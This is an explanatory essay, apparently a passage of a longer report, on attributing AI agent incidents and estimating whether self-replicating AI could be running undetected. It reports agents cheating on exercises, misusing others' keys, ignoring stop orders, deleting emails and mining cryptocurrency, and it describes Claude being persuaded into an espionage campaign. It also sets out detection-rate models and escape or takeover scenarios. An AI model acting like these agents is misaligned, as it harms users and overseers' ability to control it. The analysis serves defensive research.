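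The agents' posts nearly stopped the next day, which suggests that somebody at OpenAI was able to stop them. This doesn't quite rule out an outside customer, because OpenAI can close a customer's account. The researchers had a strong circumstantial case that OpenAI was running the agents, but they needed the company to confirm it.

OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (2026). The admission is credible because it was embarrassing, and it settles who ran the agents.

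OpenAI also denied intending the activity by calling it misalignment. Von Arx had told Reuters it seemed "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted the agents to do this. The agents were helping each other cheat on the company's own exercises, so OpenAI had little to gain. Outsiders still can't read the agents' instructions or reasoning, and the researchers don't know whether the exercise was for training or testing.

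### What remained unproven at the later sites

Investigators linked other sites to the German wiki mainly by matching text, usernames and subjects. Satter and Seetharaman report that some also traced posts to Azure. Most of these links connect one site to another, so the case against OpenAI at the later sites depends heavily on the evidence from the wiki.

The date of a post matters because anyone could copy the names and phrases once the researchers published them on 4 September. An impostor would have found it much harder to leave matching text months earlier, on a site that kept its own record of when each edit arrived.

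When Axios reported on the volunteers' search, most of the new sites were still untraced and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The agents were very likely part of the same group where long strings matched, but the link was much weaker where a site had only a few posts on a similar subject.

Some records could lead investigators to the wrong person. Nolan reports that agents found other people's access keys on the open web and used them to request crime statistics from an FBI website. An investigator using the website's records could trace those requests to the owner of a key, who may have had nothing to do with the agents.

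The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated similar activity on its own systems. It found unauthorised edits, most of them tests, and failed attempts to compromise a note-taking tool. But in Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, the foundation says only that OpenAI "likely" operated some of the agents. Its chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, complained about how much effort the attribution took. Wikimedia has technical staff and its own server logs to work with, and a teacher who runs a chemistry wiki would have little chance of getting as far.

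### GTG-1002 and the provider's records

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It investigated for ten days and closed the accounts involved. In November it described the activity as an espionage campaign, which it called GTG-1002. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and said that a small number of the attacks had succeeded.

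As the provider, Anthropic could read what the attackers typed and what Claude did in response. It estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target. The attackers had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Claude also claimed to have found login details that turned out not to work. A victim might have seen only the failed logins, which an unskilled human attacker could also have caused.

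Outsiders couldn't check this account. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish the evidence for its conclusion about China. It also published no indicators of compromise, so other organisations couldn't search their logs for the same attackers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could.

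The figure of 80% to 90% also depends on how you count the work. A person can choose a target in a minute, and that choice may matter more than hours of automated scanning. Soon after publication, Anthropic corrected another number, changing its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody outside the company had the records to work out the right figure.

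The critics had no evidence that the campaign was invented, and Google's later discoveries of AI attack tools in real intrusions make Anthropic's main claim more plausible. But readers had to take Anthropic's word for the details that distinguish an AI-run attack from one in which people used AI heavily. The wiki researchers published their data for anyone to check, but they couldn't see inside the agents. An independent investigator with access to a provider's records could reduce both problems, as METR and Redwood partly did at OpenAI.

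### When the model runs on hijacked machines

If an open-weight model runs on hijacked machines, no provider has records of it, so investigators have only the data from those machines and their network traffic.

A weights file would be the best evidence of which model was involved. If it is an exact copy of a published file, its fingerprint identifies the model. Compressing or retraining the model changes the fingerprint, but the file's structure may still reveal which family the model belongs to. The harness, instructions and notes would be more useful for finding the operator, if nobody has wiped the disk.

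Knowing the model hardly narrows down the operator, since a popular open-weight model may have millions of downloads. Network addresses may not help much either, because most will belong to other victims. Investigators may have to hope that the operator reused harness code that links two incidents, or made a mistake like the unsecured server where Google found exploit_agent.

### Identifying a model from its output

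Without a weights file, investigators can try to recognise the model from the text or code it wrote. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. When tested on new answers from the same five models, it identified the right one 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the differences between the models remained after another model rewrote or translated the answers.

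Code is more relevant to an intrusion. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a C program. It chose correctly among five models for 95.4% of programs. When the choice was between two closely related OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, it was right about 97.6% of the time.

If the model is still running and will answer questions, investigators can test it directly. LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, sends a model a few chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. With eight questions, it identified 42 model versions with an error rate below 5%. Responders usually want to disconnect an intruder quickly, so they may not get the chance to run this test.

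The error rates would probably be higher in a real investigation, because the right answer in these tests was always one of the included models. Suppose investigators collect 100 malicious programs, and the five models in the code test wrote 60 of them. A classifier with an error rate of 4.6% would identify about 57 of those correctly. If it always has to pick one of the five models, it will get the other 40 wrong, making about 43 errors in total. A classifier that can answer "none of these" would do better, but it would also reject some programs that it should have recognised.

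Evidence from an intrusion is also messier than test data. A victim's logs may contain only short commands, which give a classifier much less information than a whole program would. Developers sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, which could make their outputs harder to tell apart. Even a perfect classifier would identify only which model wrote the code.

### Tracing copies back to the start

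Investigators could try to find who started a self-spreading AI by tracing it back machine by machine, but they would need usable logs from each one. If each machine has a 50% chance of having them, independently of the others, the chance of tracing one copy back through ten machines is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With a 90% chance per machine, it rises to about 35%.

Symantec traced Stuxnet back toward its source because every copy carried a record of the computers it had passed through. An AI agent might keep notes that serve the same purpose, but investigators couldn't count on that, and an agent can write false notes. Tracing several copies would improve the odds of finding the source, but their paths would eventually meet, and if the owner of one of the first machines had wiped it, every path might end there.

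Finding the first machine could reveal who ran the agent, but investigators would need its original instructions to learn what that person wanted.

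## How likely is it that self-spreading AI is already active and unnoticed?

An AI is probably not copying itself across the internet in large numbers today, because somebody would almost certainly have noticed. A handful of copies on neglected machines is harder to rule out. The lack of reports is only weak evidence against them, and the best evidence is that few models can yet reliably carry out every step of spreading.

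### What the absence of reports can prove

Suppose that on any given day, somebody has a small chance, *h*, of noticing a particular machine that runs a copy. The chance that nobody notices it that day is 1 − *h*. If all the machines together have run for *M* machine-days and the chances are independent, the probability that nobody has noticed any of them is (1 − *h*)ᴹ, which is very close to exp(−*hM*) for small *h*.

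Ten machines running for a year total 3,650 machine-days. One copy that doubles every week becomes 1,024 copies after ten weeks, for a total of 7 × (2¹⁰ − 1) / ln 2, or about 10,300 machine-days.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of *h* for an AI, so the rates below are only illustrations. If *h* were 0.001, a machine would run for an average of 1,000 days before anyone noticed it, and at 0.00001 the average would be about 274 years.

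| Population | Machine-days | Chance that nobody has noticed, *h* = 0.001 | *h* = 0.0001 | *h* = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, doubling weekly for ten weeks | 10,300 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| Ten copies, not growing, for a year | 3,650 | 2.6% | 69% | 96% |

At the highest rate, silence is strong evidence against both populations. At the lowest, it is hardly evidence at all.

Growth limits how long a population can stay hidden, even when each copy is hard to notice. At the highest rate, the doubling population has a 50% chance of having been discovered after about six weeks. Making each copy a hundred times harder to notice delays that point only to about 13 weeks, because seven more doublings produce 128 times as many copies. For ten machines that don't grow, the same change delays the 50% point from 69 days to 19 years.

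The formula also limits how fast an older population could have grown without being noticed. If one copy started six months ago, there is an even chance that nobody has noticed it or its descendants only if the population doubled no faster than about every 55 days at the highest rate, or every 15 or 16 days at the lowest. Zhou and Freeman expect a household replicator to have a "doubling time of days". A replicator that fast could be hidden today only if it started recently, stopped growing or died out.

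### Noticed, but not recognised as AI

Suppose *h* is 0.001, but only one in a hundred people who notice a copy realise it is an AI. The rate of recognition is then 0.00001. In the ten-week example, about ten people would find something odd on a machine, but there would still be a 90% chance that none of them realised an AI was involved.

The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and the real chance should vary a lot depending on who finds the program. The owner of a television box would almost never recognise an AI, but a malware analyst who found several gigabytes of model weights next to an attack program probably would.

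If a finder also needs four weeks to investigate and publish, then after ten weeks of doubling the public would know only about discoveries from the first six weeks, which account for 636 of the 10,300 machine-days. At *h* = 0.001, even if every finder recognises the AI, this delay raises the chance of public silence from 0.003% to 53%. The German wiki activity took 116 days to become public, and with a delay that long, none of the discoveries in this example would be public yet. The lack of public reports today is therefore mostly evidence about what was happening several months ago.

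People can also see an AI where there isn't one. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected "SI", or superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Mullin himself was 98% certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks. Investigators linked the aviation disruption to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. Until there is a confirmed case, vague reports of this kind should barely change anyone's estimate.

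### From silence to a probability

Bayes' rule combines how likely something seemed beforehand, called the prior, with how well it fits the evidence. If the prior that a self-spreading AI is active is 5%, 50 out of 1,000 imaginary worlds contain one and 950 don't.

If a real case would stay unreported 90% of the time, 45 of the 50 worlds are silent, and so are all 950 of the others. The probability of a hidden AI, given silence, is 45 out of 995, or about 4.5%. If a real case would stay unreported only 3% of the time, the figure is 1.5 out of 951.5, or about 0.16%. For a prior *p* and a chance *s* that a real case stays unreported, the general formula is:

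probability after silence = *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*)

Someone who starts at 20% would end at about 18% if real cases usually stay hidden, or about 0.7% if they are usually noticed. In the first case, the answer is roughly what the person believed before.

Silence also changes which kind of AI is worth worrying about. If the 5% is split equally between the doubling population at *h* = 0.001 and the ten quiet machines at *h* = 0.00001, silence lowers the total to about 2.5%, nearly all of it from the quiet machines.

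The prior has to come mainly from what models can do. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* (October 2026) reports Anthropic's assurance that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today. This is more convincing as a judgement about capability than as a claim that no network contains one. For household devices, a 5% prior looks too high, because the models that fit on them still can't reliably complete self-replication, as Tom's Hardware points out. It is less clear whether 5% is too high for servers with good graphics processors, because mid-sized models have already copied themselves between such machines in easy tests.

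### Where the calculation goes wrong

Real detections aren't independent. Copies of one program tend to share its weak points, so an antivirus product that misses one will probably miss the others. Detecting ten copies on one company's network also depends on the same security team. This leaves fewer separate chances of discovery than the formula assumes, so a lack of detections is less surprising.

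Not knowing *h* has a similar effect. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.00001. Using the formula for the doubling population to calculate the chance of silence at each rate, then averaging the results, gives 45%. Putting the average rate into the formula instead gives 0.5%, which is far too low. A modest possibility that the copies are very hard to notice can therefore make silence much less reassuring than it seems.

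The rate can also fall over time, because defenders remove the conspicuous copies first, leaving the ones that are harder to find. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay about agents that copy themselves as text files, warns that evolutionary dynamics could make the threat escalate quickly once it appears.

Other errors go in the opposite direction. A large population may produce signs that no single machine would, such as a rise in scanning across the internet. Publishing one find also helps people discover the rest, as when volunteers used the wiki agents' phrases to find more sites. This doesn't make the first find any more likely, but if the finder reports it, the other copies of a widespread AI probably won't stay hidden for long.

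The Conficker worm gives a rough idea of how low *h* can be. According to Bilge and Dumitras, it infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it. If infections rose steadily over 60 days, that is about 11 million machine-days. For the worm to have an even chance of going undetected that long, *h* would have to be about 0.00000006, some 160 times lower than the lowest rate in the table. Conficker is an extreme case, and security software has improved since 2008, but 0.00001 still does not seem unreasonably low for a neglected device.

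### Four scenarios

"Self-spreading AI" covers situations that need different resources and that different people would notice.

| Scenario | What it needs | Who would probably notice first | Could it be running unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast worm | Many vulnerable machines with enough computing power | Network operators and security firms | Only if it started in the last few weeks |
| Small population that barely grows | A few neglected machines and some limit on growth | The machines' owners, who might not recognise it | Yes, if a model that fits can do the job |
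| Agent that pays for rented computers | An account and a steady income | Cloud and model providers | Perhaps a few copies |
| Criminal botnet that uses a model | A criminal and a source of computing power | Victims and security firms, as ordinary malware | Quite likely, though the AI may not copy itself |

#### A fast worm

A worm that doubles every day has about 16,000 copies after two weeks and has run for a total of 23,600 machine-days. At *h* = 0.00001, there is still a 79% chance that nobody has noticed it. A week later it has two million copies and three million machine-days. By then the expected number of discoveries is 30, and the chance of none is practically zero.

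The experts in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* doubt that a worm could get that far. Vishal Misra of Columbia University points out that the internet consists of millions of routers from different manufacturers with different operating systems. "That diversity is a defense," he said. An AI that can work out how unfamiliar devices operate weakens that defence, but each new kind of system would still take it time and failed attempts. John Thickstun of Cornell University thinks computing power is the main obstacle, since advanced chips are scarce and an AI would need human help to get many more of them.

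Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* says Anthropic raised the possibility of a household botnet breaking into data centres to grow faster. That might solve the shortage of computing power, but data centres have staff who monitor their machines, so the average *h* would probably rise.

#### A small population that barely grows

The lack of reports is weakest as evidence against a few copies running on home devices. But a population that depends on replacing lost copies is likely to die out or grow rather than stay small for long. Suppose each copy leaves a Poisson-distributed number of successors, averaging one, before it disappears, and a generation takes five days. Ten such copies have only about a 23% chance of having any descendants after a year. If the average is 1.1, the expected population grows about a thousandfold in that time.

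The number of copies would stay at around ten only if each copy lasted a long time without needing a successor, or if something capped the total. The cap could come from a shortage of suitable machines or from a person who designed the AI to stay small. Without some such reason, the table's ten quiet machines are less plausible than they look from the arithmetic alone.

A large household botnet would be much easier to find. According to an AFP report in The Herald, Anthropic's researchers based their estimate of how far a worm could spread on Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices at its peak. They called the estimate rough because it used one type of gadget and one past botnet. A worm that started as a single copy and doubled every week would take 21 weeks to reach that size. By then its copies would have run for a total of about 21 million machine-days, and even at *h* =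 0.00001 we would expect around 210 discoveries.

Internet providers might notice an infection before the device's owner does. According to Engadget, Anthropic suggests that providers notify customers whose devices are infected and limit them to a short list of safe websites, as some did during the Mirai outbreak. A provider that looked for infections would raise *h* for every neglected device on its network.

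#### An agent that pays for its own computers

In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes an AI that arranges its own cloud computing. Its developer could no longer turn it off, because the AI would be paying for the service itself or running at the expense of someone who didn't know it was there. He thinks it could then hack more hardware or find money such as Bitcoin.

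Renting a computer creates no victim, so *h* could be very low. Money is a tighter limit. If each copy runs on one graphics processor at $2 an hour, it costs about $17,500 a year. The population that doubles for ten weeks would cost about $49,000 a day by the end. An agent that stole the money would give its victims a reason to investigate, and one that earned it would need customers.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading models consistently did well at obtaining computing power, including by using cloud providers' websites, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep their access. Models have improved since then, so these difficulties are now weaker evidence against self-spreading AI already being active and unnoticed.

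An agent could save money by copying only its text files and using a commercial model, though the provider could then read its requests. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, as an example of an agent that could spread this way.

An AI company could also be paying for the AI's computing power without knowing it. Wiblin, discussing a METR report on unauthorised AI deployments inside AI companies, suggests that a model might take extra computing power because developers train models to solve problems aggressively. Outsiders would not see this, so the lack of outside reports is not evidence against it.

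#### A criminal botnet that uses a model

This scenario needs the fewest new developments, because criminals already run botnets and use AI agents. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Google and Anthropic had just described several new cases of hackers automating attacks with groups of agents. In a number of cases, Anthropic saw attackers switch to open models after its safeguards hindered them.

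Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an AI botnet has a weakness ordinary ones don't, because it needs a model and computing power. A commercial provider can cut the botnet off, and an attacker who uses an open model has to pay to run it. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," he said. That is a good argument against a very large AI botnet, but a smaller one could run its model on victims' hardware. The Toronto worm was designed to do that, and the agent Symantec captured was looking for other people's exposed models.

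Victims would probably notice some infections, but they might not realise that AI was behind them. Sabin cites Calif, whose researchers used AI models to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything. AI-built or AI-directed malware of this kind may well be spreading unrecognised now, though it wouldn't necessarily count as self-replicating AI.

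### Krueger's claim that rogue AI is already here

In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) argued in March that AI agents turning against people was no longer hypothetical. He is an AI researcher who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the race to superintelligence. He based his argument on three cases from a period of about three weeks. One agent published an article attacking a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another, used by Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her orders to stop. A third, a Chinese agent, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

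These cases support his claim if "rogue" means acting against the wishes of the people in charge, but none of them involved an agent copying itself. They are at most weak evidence of a hidden self-spreading AI, because agents with broad permissions can misbehave whether or not one exists. If the cases were 1.2 times as likely in a world with a hidden self-spreading AI as in a world without one, a prior probability of 5% would rise to about 5.9%.

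Yue's agent also didn't go unnoticed, since its owner was watching. The mining case may have taken longer to attract attention. Krueger dates it to March, but Live Science describes what looks like the same case and attributes it to a December 2025 study.

Krueger makes a stronger point when he says that developers don't have to report incidents like the mining case or let outsiders investigate them. Even California's reporting law probably wouldn't cover a similar case. Whether or not his examples are convincing, weak reporting rules make a lack of reports less reliable as evidence that nothing has happened.

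Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar claim in November. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he said, as quoted by Hindustan Times. He cited OpenAI's July incident. That incident makes an accidental release more plausible because it shows that agents can do serious damage without permission. But it was not a full escape, which Sourbut still classes as hypothetical.

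### The sceptics

Many sceptics are responding to predictions of a much bigger event. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions don't explain how the concept would become reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive. Both objections are consistent with the arithmetic, which also makes a hidden giant botnet very improbable, but they have little bearing on whether ten copies could be running unnoticed in ten homes.

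Jamieson O'Reilly's objection is more useful here because it concerns *h* directly. Futurism reports that he told The Guardian that Palisade's results might look far less scary in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring". That means a high *h* for large models on company networks. He also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with local models. A specialist would probably have heard of a recognised case, but not of one that had been mistaken for a cryptocurrency miner.

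Some experts object to the word "rogue". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who helped discover fast16 and sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the Hugging Face breach was negligence. Misra said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". They may be right about the cause, but that is no reason to worry less about hidden copies, because negligence is common and a carelessly run agent could spread just as well as a hostile one.

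Others see more immediate threats than self-spreading AI. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that malicious humans using AI were the biggest current threat, and cautioned that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, considered self-replication probably less urgent than ransomware and stolen passwords. Their views are consistent with the four scenarios, of which the criminal botnet is the most likely to exist already.

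Michael Bailey told Engadget that AI will change who does the work of building botnets. "It's not going to do new stuff," he said, and he expects familiar measures such as patching and good passwords to remain the right defence. Chris Canal of EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, was only mildly surprised by Anthropic's timing. He would have predicted that the time to be really worried was the summer of 2027.
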